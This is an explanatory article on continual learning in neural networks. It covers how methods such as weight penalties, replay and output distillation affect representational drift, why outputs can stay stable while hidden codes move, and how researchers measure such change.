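# Stable task performance with changing internal representations in continually trained networks

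## Continual learning, forgetting and representational drift

Continual learning means training one neural network on a sequence of tasks, or on a changing stream of data, without starting from scratch each time. The practical reason for it is to reduce the cost of training. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), companies tend to retrain entire networks periodically on all their data, old and new, because further training on the new data alone makes a network lose much of what it could do before. Researchers have developed several methods that reduce this loss. They usually judge a method by the network's accuracy on earlier tasks, such as whether it still sorts old pictures correctly after learning to sort new ones. This accuracy does not show what has happened inside the network.

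A network can keep performing an old task accurately while its internal activity changes substantially, and the amount of change depends on the training method. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained an image classifier on twenty tasks in a row, and a recurrent network, whose units feed activity back to one another over time, on eighteen. After each task, they passed the same first-task inputs through the network. When training mixed in stored examples of old tasks, accuracy on those tasks stayed high, but the activity moved further from its earlier pattern as the network learned more tasks. In the image classifier, activity changed by an intermediate amount when the training method constrained only the network's outputs. A strong penalty on changing the weights nearly froze the activity, and the network then learned later tasks badly.

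### Hidden layers, readouts and forgetting

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of adjustable weights and applies a simple nonlinear function; the numbers that come out are its activations. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. A layer's representation of an input, or its code for that input, is the vector of activations that the layer produces for it. The final layer, the readout, is usually linear. If $h$ is the last hidden representation, the readout computes

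$$z = Wh + b,$$

where $z$ holds one score for each possible answer and the highest score decides. Training can change $W$ and $b$ as well as $h$. So the answers can survive a change in $h$ in two ways: $h$ moves in directions that $W$ ignores (the readout's null space), or the readout changes along with the code.

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures the error on a batch of examples. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. When a network moves from task A to task B, the batches contain only B's examples, so the loss no longer reflects damage to A. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 found that simple networks lost most of what they had learned from a first set of data after only a little training on a second. Early researchers had expected milder damage,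 and Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the many small updates would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. McCloskey and Cohen called the forgetting "catastrophic" because it was so much worse than in humans, and the phenomenon is still called catastrophic forgetting.

A network that forgets task A when it is later trained on task B can learn both if training interleaves their examples, as van de Ven and colleagues point out. Weights that serve both tasks therefore exist, but sequential training does not find them, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) argue in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that a large network has many weight settings that perform equally well on A, so some setting that is good for B probably lies close to the one that training found for A. This redundancy also allows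 internal representations to change while the network's answers stay the same, since the network can move from one of these settings to another.

Preventing forgetting often limits how much a network can change, which also limits how much it can learn. Researchers call this trade-off between stability (keeping performance on old tasks) and plasticity (remaining able to learn new ones) the stability-plasticity dilemma. Storing all the data and always training on all of it would avoid the dilemma, but would use the storage and computation that continual learning is meant to save.

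### Task-incremental and class-incremental tests

"Still performs the old task" can mean quite different things, depending on what information the network receives at test time. van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, use the example of an agent that first learns about cats and dogs and later about cows and horses. In task-incremental learning the test names the task. The agent has to tell cats from dogs, or cows from horses, but never a cat from a cow. In class-incremental learning the test shows an animal and nothing else, and the agent must choose among all four. Formally, the task-incremental network learns a mapping from an input and a task label to an answer within that task, $\mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{C} \to \mathcal{Y}$, while the class-incremental network must produce the task label as well, $\mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{C} \times \mathcal{Y}$.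 (A third type, domain-incremental learning, keeps the same set of answers and changes the kind of input, as when a car learns to drive in new weather.)

Class-incremental learning is harder than task-incremental learning because the network must distinguish classes it never saw together. In task-incremental learning, a designer could avoid forgetting entirely by giving each task its own network, so the interesting problem is to share one network across tasks and still perform well.

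Most of the evidence on changing representations comes from task-incremental tests. Si and Qin divide 100 image classes into twenty tasks of five, and at test time they compare only the scores for the five classes in the image's task. If later training raised the scores of all the newer classes, a first-task image would still be classified correctly among its own five classes but could be misclassified among all 100. Stable performance is therefore easier to reach in these experiments than in a class-incremental version, and Si and Qin caution that class-incremental learning may produce a different pattern of change.

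### What each method holds fixed

The simplest way to train a network on a sequence of tasks is to minimize only the current task's loss. Experimenters use this "naive" training as a baseline to measure how much a network forgets without protection. Methods that reduce forgetting add a term to the loss or restrict the weight updates, and they differ in what they try to keep constant.

Weight penalties hold weights near their old values. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive from Bayes' rule. If training data consist of task A and then task B, the log-probability of the weights given all the data equals, up to a constant, the log-probability of B's data given the weights plus the log-probability of the weights given A's data. Everything about A that matters for training on B therefore sits in one distribution over weights. That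 distribution is intractable, so they approximate it by a Gaussian centered on $\theta^*_A$, the weights at the end of task A, and arrive at the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{EWC}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the loss on the new task, $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts, and $F_i$ is the diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix for weight $i$, which measures how strongly the network's output probabilities respond to that weight. The penalty pulls each weight toward its old value, and pulls harder on weights that mattered more to the old task.

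EWC must penalize changes to some weights more than others. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in its own fixed way. With plain gradient descent, the network forgot the first task. An equal penalty on changes to every weight protected the first task fairly well but left too little freedom to learn the second. Only EWC allowed the network to retain the first task and learn the second. With more than two tasks, the penalties are summed, and Si and Qin keep a separate penalty for each earlier task. Synaptic intelligence (SI), another weight penalty, differs mainly in estimating each weight's importance during training, from the path the weights take.

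Output distillation keeps the old answers and lets the weights go where they like. In Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, introduced for image classifiers, the procedure starts before any training on the new task. The old network processes every new-task image, and the method records the probabilities it assigns to the old classes. Training then minimizes, apart from ordinary weight decay,

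$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{new} + \lambda_o \mathcal{L}_{old}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{old} = -\sum_i y_o'^{(i)} \log \hat{y}_o'^{(i)},$$

where $y_o'$ are the recorded probabilities and $\hat{y}_o'$ the current ones. The primes mark a softening step: each probability is raised to the power $1/T$ and the results are rescaled to sum to one, which gives small probabilities more weight. Li and Hoiem use $T = 2$.

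LwF needs no data from the old task, but this is also a weakness because images from the new task may represent the old one poorly. Less Forgetting Learning, a similar method that Li and Hoiem discuss, discourages change in the shared representation and keeps the old final layer fixed. LwF instead trains the hidden layers and the old readout together and constrains only the network's outputs, so its internal representations can change.

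Replay holds performance on stored examples. A memory buffer $\mathcal{M}$ keeps some of the old training data, and the network trains on both:

$$\mathcal{L}_{replay}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{new}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{M}}(\theta).$$

The replay loss has no term for the old weights or activations, and the stored examples carry their correct labels, so even the old scores may change. Any weights that still classify the buffer correctly are acceptable. A variant called averaged gradient episodic memory instead trains on the new loss under the constraint that the loss on old examples must not rise. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because the buffer would have to grow in proportion, though experimenters often keep it small. Si and Qin stored 300 pictures per class in their main image experiment.

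Gradient projection restricts the directions in which weights may move. Let $g$ be the gradient of the new task's loss, and let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions judged harmful to old tasks. The update is

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,(I - UU^\top)\,g,$$

with $\eta$ the step size. The weights can travel any distance in the remaining directions. How much this protects depends on the choice of $U$. If it blocks every change that would alter the activations for old inputs, layer by layer, the old code cannot move. A choice that blocks only changes to the old outputs leaves the code free to move behind them.

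The last family of methods gives each task its own parts of the network. Progressive neural networks freeze the weights of earlier tasks ($\Delta\theta_{old} = 0$), which keeps the representations for those tasks unchanged, and add new units for each new task. Li and Hoiem note that this makes the network grow substantially. Context-dependent gating keeps the network the same size and switches off a different random subset of hidden units for each task. Gating alone doesn't guarantee that old representations stay unchanged, because two tasks can share active units.

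Most of these ideas date from 2016 and the years just after, but they are still used. *STABLE* (2026) presents an optimizer for continual learning and tests it both alone and in combination with EWC, LwF and replay on sequences of up to 100 tasks.

### Representational drift

Activations always change when weights change, so drift needs a stricter definition than any change in representation. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025), a review since published in *Trends Open*, sets three conditions: the representation of a task's inputs changes, performance on that task stays the same, and the change accumulates over time instead of reverting. The second condition separates drift from learning and forgetting, in which performance rises or falls. It therefore rules out the large changes under naive training, because performance on earlier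 tasks falls. The third condition excludes noise that shifts activations only temporarily from their usual values.

The review also states the definition in symbols: the inputs $x$ and outputs $y$ stay the same while the representation $h_l$ at layer $l$ differs between two points in time. Requiring unchanged outputs is stricter than requiring unchanged performance. If the scores for three classes go from 5, 1 and 1 to 3, 2 and 1, the output changes but the predicted class stays the same. The image experiments mostly track accuracy, which is the weaker condition, and in practice "unchanged" means that accuracy stays high, even if it varies. Keeping the inputs constant is easy in an artificial network. The experimenter saves a copy of the weights after each task and passes the same probe set, a fixed collection of old-task inputs, through every copy.

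The term "representational drift" comes from neuroscience. *Causes and consequences of representational drift* (Rule, O'Leary and Harvey, 2019) applies it to ongoing changes in neural activity that occur without obvious changes in behavior. Its main example is an experiment by Driscoll and colleagues in which mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze and turned left or right according to a visual cue. The mice chose correctly more than 90% of the time for weeks. Over that time, activity in the posterior parietal cortex, a region that the task requires, reorganized almost completely, most often because individual neurons dropped out of the pattern or joined it. Damage from the recording equipment and mistakes in matching cells across days could produce similar results, but *Representational drift* (Driscoll, Duncker and Harvey, 2022) argues that such problems are unlikely to explain all of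 the change. The paper also questions the name, because "representation" presumes that the activity is an internal map of the world, and "drift" has a specific meaning in physics, distinct from diffusion, that the brain data may not fit. The effect is common in the hippocampus and mostly absent from motor areas.

### Which methods should allow drift

van der Veldt and colleagues go through the methods of continual learning and ask of each whether an old code could drift under it. Their reasoning follows from what the method constrains. Freezing a task's part of the network fixes its code directly, and a penalty on important weights should work against changes in the code too. Replay is different. If new learning alters an early layer's response to old inputs, the stored examples give later layers the chance to adjust to the alteration, and the answer comes out right from a different code.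 The review treats output distillation as a form of replay that uses the old network's graded probabilities in place of correct labels, and expects the same of it. Gradient projection leaves some directions open, and the code may move along those.

The table below follows the review's own, with a column added for what each family holds fixed.

| Method family | What it holds fixed | Prediction for the old task's code |
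|---|---|---|
| Frozen or task-specific parts | The parts of the network assigned to the old task | Incompatible with drift |
| Weight penalties (EWC, SI) | Important weights, near their old values | Incompatible with drift |
| Gradient projection | Directions of weight change | Allows drift |
| Replay | Performance on stored examples | Allows drift |
| Output distillation (LwF) | Old outputs, on chosen inputs | Allows drift |
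| Resetting weights or adding noise | Nothing from old tasks | Could induce drift |

The methods in the last row address loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. They do not prevent forgetting, so Van der Veldt and colleagues expect drift from them only when they are combined with a method that prevents forgetting, such as replay. "Allows" means only that drift can occur. The review describes drift as a byproduct of these methods and gives no obvious way in which it helps a network keep its old skills.

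Before Si and Qin's paper, Kao and colleagues had found that responses to old tasks stayed fairly stable under weight penalties but changed substantially under replay, while performance remained intact. Anthes and colleagues had observed responses changing under both gradient projection and output-based methods. Si and Qin argue that a direct test across different architectures and kinds of task was still missing.

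The entry for weight penalties is the least certain. EWC strongly penalizes changes only to weights that strongly affect the outputs. A weight that affects hidden activations but barely affects the outputs has a small $F_i$ and can change with little penalty, so some drift is possible in principle even under EWC. The amount of drift should depend on $\lambda$, and a penalty strong enough to prevent it may also prevent the network from learning the next task.

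## How an output can stay the same while the hidden code moves

A network can give the same answer to an old-task input after its last hidden representation changes if the change lies in the readout's null space, the readout changes to match, or the scores shift too little to alter which one is highest. Suppose a network has three hidden units and two classes, and an old-task input produces $h = (2, 1, 0)$. If the readout has rows $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$ and zero bias, the scores are $(2, 1)$, and the network correctly picks the first class.

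The table compares this network with four later versions of it. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the new code and the old one, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Change | Hidden code | Readout rows | Scores | Class | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
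| None | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) | (2, 1) | first | 1 |
| Null-space movement | (2, 1, 3) | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) | (2, 1) | first | 0.60 |
| Rotation, readout frozen | (−1, 2, 0) | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) | (−1, 2) | second | 0 |
| Rotation, readout follows | (−1, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 0), (−1, 0, 0) | (2, 1) | first | 0 |
| Small shift in scores | (1.6, 1.2, 0) | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) | (1.6, 1.2) | first | 0.98 |

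### Movement in the null space

Raising the third unit from 0 to 3 changes the code a great deal but has no effect on the scores, because both readout rows multiply that unit by zero. A null-space change can also occur in units that the readout uses. In their review of drift in the brain, Rule and colleagues give the example of a feature encoded in the sum of two signals, $y_1 + y_2$. If the activities change from $(2, 1)$ to $(0, 3)$, the sum is still 3 because the decrease in the first signal cancels the increase in the second.

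Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023), in *Keep Moving*, divide any change in the code into a part that can affect the scores and a part that cannot. They write activations as row vectors, so a change $\Delta h$ in the code changes the scores by $\Delta h W^\top$. A standard factorization of $W$, the singular value decomposition, supplies two sets of perpendicular unit vectors. The columns of $C$ span the readout range, which contains every combination of the rows of $W$. The columns of $N$ span the null space, which contains every direction perpendicular to those rows. Together they cover the whole activation space, so

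$$\Delta h = \Delta h\,CC^\top + \Delta h\,NN^\top.$$

Each row of $W$ is perpendicular to each column of $N$, so $N^\top W^\top = 0$. However large the null-space part is, it adds $\Delta h\,NN^\top W^\top = 0$ to the scores, so their entire change comes from the range part. In the example, $C$ holds the first two axes and $N$ the third. A move from $(2, 1, 0)$ to $(2.5, 1, 3)$ has a range part of $(0.5, 0, 0)$ and a null-space part of $(0, 0, 3)$, and the scores become $(2.5, 1)$.

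Anthes and colleagues point out that the range is only an upper bound on the directions that matter. Classifiers usually convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. A change in hidden activity from $(2, 1, 0)$ to $(3, 2, 0)$ lies entirely in the range, but it raises both scores by 1, so it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The null space is usually large. A readout for ten classes has a range of at most ten dimensions, and the main network in *Keep Moving* has 128 units in its last hidden layer, so the null space of the first task's readout has at least 118 dimensions. Rule and colleagues note that when a code has far more dimensions than its task, even random drift falls mostly in the null space. If a change is equally likely to point in any direction, on average 10/128 of its squared length, or about 8%, lies in the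 range. But the changes caused by training on a new task are not in random directions, and even a small component in the range can eventually make the old answers wrong if it keeps accumulating.

### A readout that follows

Rotating the first two units by 90 degrees turns $(2, 1, 0)$ into $(-1, 2, 0)$, which is perpendicular to the old code. The old readout now gives $(-1, 2)$ and picks the wrong class. A readout rotated in the same way, with rows $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0, 0)$, gives $(2, 1)$ again. If $R$ is the rotation, the new readout is $WR^{-1}$, and

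$$(WR^{-1})(Rh) = Wh.$$

This holds for every $h$, so the network gives exactly the same scores as before on every input.

A readout can follow the code during continual learning only if something keeps training it on the old task, as replay does. Si and Qin's image classifier has a single linear readout for all 100 classes, and under replay the loss covers every class learned so far, so the stored examples keep adjusting the readout's rows for old classes while the layers below change. Anthes and colleagues instead froze each readout after its task, even under replay and LwF, which would normally continue to train it. Because these readouts could not follow the code, the networks could keep their old answers only if the last hidden representation moved in harmless ways.

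Recordings from mice suggest that keeping an output stable can require both drift in the null space and a readout that adjusts as the code changes. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, reanalyzed the virtual-maze data of Driscoll and colleagues. They fitted linear decoders, which are weighted sums of the recorded neurons' activity, to estimate each mouse's position, speed and heading. A decoder fitted to one day's data was less accurate on more distant days. A single fixed decoder fitted to several days did better than it would have if the drift were random, but worse than a separate decoder for each day. This means some of the drift, but not all of it, lay in the null space of a fixed readout. When the researchers let the weights change by roughly 12–25% per session, the decoder was nearly as accurate as the separate daily decoders.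 However, the brain areas that receive these signals may combine them differently from the researchers' decoders.

### What linear and ReLU layers allow

In a linear network, rotation is one of many changes that the next layer can undo. Suppose that $W_1$ maps the input to the hidden layer and $W_2$ maps the hidden layer to the output. For any invertible matrix $Q$, the replacement

$$W_1 \to QW_1, \qquad W_2 \to W_2Q^{-1}$$

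changes the hidden code from $h$ to $Qh$ and leaves the output alone. $Q$ may rotate the code, stretch it or mix its units. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, simulated a random walk through weight settings that all compute the same function. The output stayed fixed while the hidden code moved, and a linear decoder fitted to the starting code soon failed, just as a frozen readout would.

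The nonlinear functions in most networks rule out most of these changes. ReLU, the common choice, replaces negative values with zero. Suppose two inputs produce the values $(2, 1)$ and $(2, 5)$ in the first two units, and the original readout puts them in different classes. A 90-degree rotation before the ReLU gives $(-1, 2)$ and $(-5, 2)$, and the ReLU turns both into $(0, 2)$, so no readout can put the two inputs in different classes.

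Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, identified the invertible linear changes that the next layer can undo exactly, for several nonlinear functions. With ReLU, these changes can only reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number. For example, swapping the first two units of $(2, 1, 0)$ and then doubling the second gives $(1, 4, 0)$, and a readout with rows $(0, \tfrac{1}{2}, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 0)$ restores the scores $(2, 1)$.

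Researchers tested this restriction on a five-layer image classifier. They transformed the weights of one layer, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the later layers. The network lost much less accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation. But the restriction applies to exact recovery on all possible inputs. A trained network has to work only on the inputs it receives, so later layers may still compensate approximately for other changes.

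Spare units add further freedom. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer and show that a broad class of exact symmetries acts on the code in only three ways: by adding, duplicating and scaling the responses of units. With these operations, two units can exchange roles gradually while the scores stay constant:

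1. The third unit's incoming weights change until it copies the first, so the code becomes $(2, 1, 2)$. The readout still gives this unit no weight.
2. The readout moves its weight from the first unit to the third. Its first row becomes $(1-s, 0, s)$, with $s$ rising from 0 to 1, and the first score remains $2(1-s) + 2s = 2$.
3. The first unit no longer affects the scores and can fall silent. The code is now $(0, 1, 2)$, and its cosine similarity to the original is 0.20.

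In a recording of the hidden layer, one unit would appear to drop out of the code and another to join it.

A wider network can change its hidden code more while computing the same function. Theiss and colleagues consider the pairwise similarities among $P$ probe inputs in the hidden code of a ReLU network. If the inputs are suitably independent, as a small set of images generally is, then for any chosen pattern of similarities, some network computing the same function matches that pattern or its opposite with a correlation arbitrarily close to perfect. This requires at most $P(P-1)/2 - 1$ units beyond the minimum for that function, which is 44 extra units for ten inputs.

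These results describe which codes are possible, but training may reach only some of them. Braun and colleagues found that in the linear network solutions least sensitive to weight noise, the training data completely determine the pairwise similarities, so the codes can only rotate or reflect. The same is true of the linear solutions with the smallest weights. Si and Qin used weight decay, which discourages large weights, so their networks probably had less freedom than the symmetries alone would allow.

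### Slack in the decision

At $(1.6, 1.2, 0)$ the scores have changed, but the first is still higher, so the network gives the same answer. The softmax probability of the correct class has fallen from 0.73 to 0.60. The decision boundary lies where the first two units are equal, and the code's distance from it has fallen from about 0.71 to 0.28. The code can also move far away from the boundary without changing the answer. At $(5, 1, 0)$ the probability of the correct class is 0.98.

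Continual learning methods differ in which output changes they allow. Suppose the recorded probability for the correct class is 0.73. On the inputs it covers, Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalizes any departure from that value, whether to 0.60 or to 0.98. Replay trains on the correct label, so its loss increases if the probability drops to 0.60 but decreases if it rises to 0.98. Replay can therefore keep pushing the scores away from their old values while preserving the answer.

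Braun and colleagues showed how much the hidden code can change when only the labels must stay the same. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants. Throughout, they required the network to keep assigning every training image to the same class. The experiment shows that such a network exists, though nothing in ordinary training would favor it.

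Stable accuracy is a still weaker condition because it does not require the predicted labels to stay the same. If a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly both before and after it learns a new task, the ten errors may fall on entirely different images, in which case 20 labels have changed. If researchers report only accuracy, readers cannot distinguish this case from one in which the scores stayed exactly the same.

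### Many layers and many readouts

The layers above a hidden layer together act as its readout. Godfrey and colleagues prove that each layer can undo an allowed transformation of the layer below, so every hidden code in a ReLU network can change while the final scores stay exactly the same. Residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, reduce this freedom because the layers they join must all undergo the same transformation. Si and Qin used a ResNet-18, which has such connections.

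Several layers can also each compensate for part of a change, as Rule and colleagues suggest for brain areas in their review. Suppose that an early linear layer's code rotates by 90 degrees, the next layer undoes 60 degrees, and the readout undoes another 20. In the three-unit example, the remaining 10 degrees change the scores from $(2, 1)$ to about $(1.80, 1.33)$, and the class is still correct. The readout does not have to follow the code perfectly, because this input would still be classified correctly with an uncorrected rotation of up to about 18 degrees in that direction.

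Changes in early layers can also disappear before they reach the output. A later layer may map a change into the readout's null space, and a ReLU removes any change in a value that stays negative. Which changes disappear depends on the input and the current weights, so a deep nonlinear network has no single null space that can be calculated once from its readout. Anthes and colleagues estimate the relevant directions at each layer from the old task's gradients, and repeat the estimate as the weights change.

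As a network learns more tasks, the null space that their readouts share shrinks. If the three-unit network learns a second task whose readout has the single row $(0, 0, 1)$, the third unit can no longer change without affecting that task's score, and every change to the code alters the output of at least one readout. In a task-incremental test, the third unit could still change safely for first-task inputs alone, because the second readout isn't used on those inputs. But the tasks share the weights below the readouts, and updating those weights will usually change the codes of both tasks' inputs.

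The main experiment in *Keep Moving* has eleven tasks of ten classes each, which gives 110 readout rows. If these rows are linearly independent, their shared null space has only 18 of the 128 dimensions. Si and Qin's network has a larger null space, with at least 412 dimensions, because its last stage has 512 channels and there are only 100 classes.

Depth adds further constraints. For deep linear networks, Anthes and colleagues derive a scheme that protects old tasks by confining updates to the intersection of several null spaces, whose number grows as $n(k-1)$ for $n$ hidden layers and $k$ tasks. They expect this intersection to shrink as $n$ or $k$ grows, but leave open how much that would hinder learning on real datasets. This most directly affects gradient projection. Replay can also adjust the old readouts, so it need not keep all movement within their shared null space.

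## How the change is measured

High accuracy on an old task does not reveal whether the hidden code stayed still, moved through the null space or moved together with the readout. To find out, researchers pass the probe set, usually images from the first task, through the checkpoints, the copies of the network that they save after each task. They then compute a similarity score $s(i,j)$ for every pair of checkpoints. Averaging over all pairs that lie $d$ tasks apart gives a curve of similarity against task gap:

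$$\bar{s}(d) = \frac{1}{T-d}\sum_{i=1}^{T-d} s(i,\,i+d),$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks.

The shape of this curve shows whether change accumulates, which is the third condition for drift. Under drift, similarity keeps falling as the gap between checkpoints grows. If every checkpoint held the same code plus some independent noise, similarity would drop at a gap of one and then stay level. The far end of the curve is based on few comparisons, since twenty checkpoints contain 19 pairs at a gap of one but only one pair at a gap of 19. Si and Qin average over ten independently initialized networks but train them all on the same task order, so their curves may partly reflect that order.

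The probe images should be ones the network has never trained on. *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions Of Representation Change In Continual Learning* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) follows first-task images through a sequence of tasks with replay, and evaluates on images kept out of both training and the replay buffer. If probe images were in the buffer, the network would keep training on them, and their representations might change differently from those of other old images.

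### The same input at two checkpoints

Let $r_i(x)$ be the activation vector for probe input $x$ at checkpoint $i$. Three measures compare it directly with $r_j(x)$:

$$\cos = \frac{r_i \cdot r_j}{\|r_i\|\,\|r_j\|}, \qquad \rho = \frac{(r_i-\bar r_i)\cdot(r_j-\bar r_j)}{\|r_i-\bar r_i\|\,\|r_j-\bar r_j\|}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\langle\|r_j-r_i\|^2\rangle}{\langle\|r_i\|^2\rangle}.$$

In the Pearson correlation $\rho$, $\bar r_i$ is the mean of the vector's elements. In the normalized distance $\delta$, the angle brackets denote an average over the probe set. Cosine similarity is unaffected by the overall size of the activations. Pearson correlation is also unaffected by adding a constant to every unit's activation. This matters after a ReLU because all activations are then zero or positive, so even unrelated codes usually have a cosine similarity well above zero. The normalized distance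 depends on changes in both size and direction, and dividing by the old activity makes layers with different activity levels comparable.

In brain recordings, responses to the same stimulus vary between repetitions, so the measure has to be adapted. Aitken, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks*, average the responses over repetitions, then define the drift vector as the later mean response minus the earlier one. They report the vector's length relative to that of the earlier mean, and the angle between the two means.

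Deng and colleagues ask which way the code moves. They put the probe activations at checkpoint $a$ in the rows of a matrix $Z_a$, and compute

$$D = H(Z_b - Z_a), \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\|DU\|_F^2}{\|D\|_F^2}.$$

Here $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ subtracts the average over the $n$ inputs, which removes any movement that all inputs share. The columns of $U$ span a chosen set of directions, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Coverage is the fraction of the remaining movement that lies in those directions.

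### Relations among inputs

A second kind of measure compares how the probe inputs are arranged at different checkpoints. For each checkpoint, Si and Qin build a similarity matrix whose entry for inputs $x_a$ and $x_b$ is the cosine between their codes. When they sort the inputs by class, similar codes within a class appear as blocks along the diagonal. If the blocks persist across checkpoints, the classes have kept their arrangement.

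Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks, condenses the comparison of two such matrices into one number. If $K$ and $L$ hold the dot products between all pairs of inputs at two checkpoints,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle HKH,\; HLH\rangle_F}{\|HKH\|_F\,\|HLH\|_F},$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle_F$ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. If $X$ and $Y$ are the activation matrices with each unit's mean subtracted, linear CKA equals $\|X^\top Y\|_F^2 \,/\, (\|X^\top X\|_F\|Y^\top Y\|_F)$. It runs from 0 to 1, and rotation, reflection and overall rescaling leave it unchanged. Si and Qin scale every activation vector to length one before computing it.

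CKA does respond to other linear changes, such as stretching one axis. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a measure that ignores every invertible linear map gives all pairs of codes the same score when a layer has more units than there are probe inputs.

The two kinds of measure can disagree completely. Suppose three probe inputs produce the activations $(2,1,0,0)$, $(1,3,0,0)$ and $(3,0,0,0)$ in four hidden units. The table shows how four changes affect each measure. The first three columns are averages over the inputs.

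| Change | Cosine | Pearson | Normalized distance | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All activations double | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All activations rise by 1 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Units 1 and 3 swap, as do units 2 and 4 | 0 | −0.61 | 2 | 1 |
| Third input gains 9 in unit 4 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 3.4 | 0.70 |

The double swap is a pure rotation of the four-dimensional space, and a ReLU network can perform it exactly because the swap only reorders units. Each input's new code is at right angles to its old one, so their cosine similarity is 0, but CKA is 1 because the dot product between any two inputs' codes is unchanged. In Si and Qin's image classifier under replay, CKA fell much less than the vector correlations over the same gaps, so much of the movement roughly preserved the relations among the old images.

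### Tests of use

Neither kind of measure shows whether the code can still support the task. For example, a readout that uses only units 1 and 2 would give the same answers after the last change in the table, even though CKA falls to 0.70. After the swap, CKA is 1, but the same readout would receive zeros for every input. Researchers test directly whether the code still supports the task in three ways.

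Researchers can apply a linear probe trained at an earlier checkpoint to the new activations. If the probe still works, the information is where it used to be. If it fails, the result is harder to interpret, because the network's own readout may still work. For instance, the probe may have relied on directions that the readout doesn't use. Researchers also apply old sparse autoencoders to updated networks.

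They can also train a fresh probe on the new activations with the old task's labels. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, define representation forgetting as

$$\mathrm{acc}\big(W_a^*,\, f_a\big) - \mathrm{acc}\big(W_b^*,\, f_b\big),$$

where $f_a$ and $f_b$ are the network before and after later training, $W_a^*$ and $W_b^*$ are the best linear classifiers for each, and both accuracies are on the old task. A fresh probe finds linearly available information wherever it has moved. It can also benefit from features that the network learned on later tasks, so a high score does not prove that the original features survived.

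The third test fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, then applies the old readout. Procrustes alignment restricts the map to a rotation or reflection:

$$Q^* = \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \|Z_b Q - Z_a\|_F.$$

An unrestricted linear map can undo more changes than a rotation or reflection can. But if there are more units than inputs, it can usually fit the old activations perfectly, whatever the new ones contain, so it needs to be tested on inputs that were not used to fit it. *Diagnosing Catastrophe* (2023) compares all three readouts on ten tasks drawn from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy fell much further with the old readouts than with fresh ones, and Procrustes alignment closed about half of the gap. So a rotation or reflection accounts for about half of the accuracy that a fresh readout recovers, and the rest requires other changes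 to the readout.

### Vectors for recurrent networks

A recurrent network produces a whole trajectory for each input, so there are several vectors to compare. Si and Qin store hidden activity in an array $\mathcal{X}[b,s,n]$, indexed by trial $b$, time step $s$ and unit $n$, and take four kinds of vector from it, following an analysis of the mouse visual cortex by Deitch and colleagues:

| Vector | Definition | What it holds |
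|---|---|---|
| Population vector (PV) | $\mathcal{X}[b,s,:]$ | All units at one moment |
| Ensemble rate vector (ERV) | $\frac{1}{S}\sum_s \mathcal{X}[b,s,:]$ | Each unit's average over the trial |
| Tuning curve vector (TCV) | $\mathcal{X}[b,:,n]$ | One unit's activity over time |
| Spatiotemporal population vector (STPV) | $\mathcal{X}[b,:,:]$, written as one long vector | All units at all moments |

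Each measure is the Pearson correlation between matching vectors at two checkpoints, averaged over trials and, where relevant, over time steps or units. The ERV averages each unit's activity over time, so it contains no information about timing. If a unit's activity over four steps changes from $(4,0,0,0)$ to $(0,0,0,4)$, its entry in the ERV stays at 1, while the correlation between its tuning curves is $-1/3$. Doubling a unit's activity at every time step does not affect its tuning curve correlation. For the image classifier, the population vector is $r_t(x)$, and the ERV comparison correlates the codes averaged over the whole probe set.

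### A disagreement about forgetting

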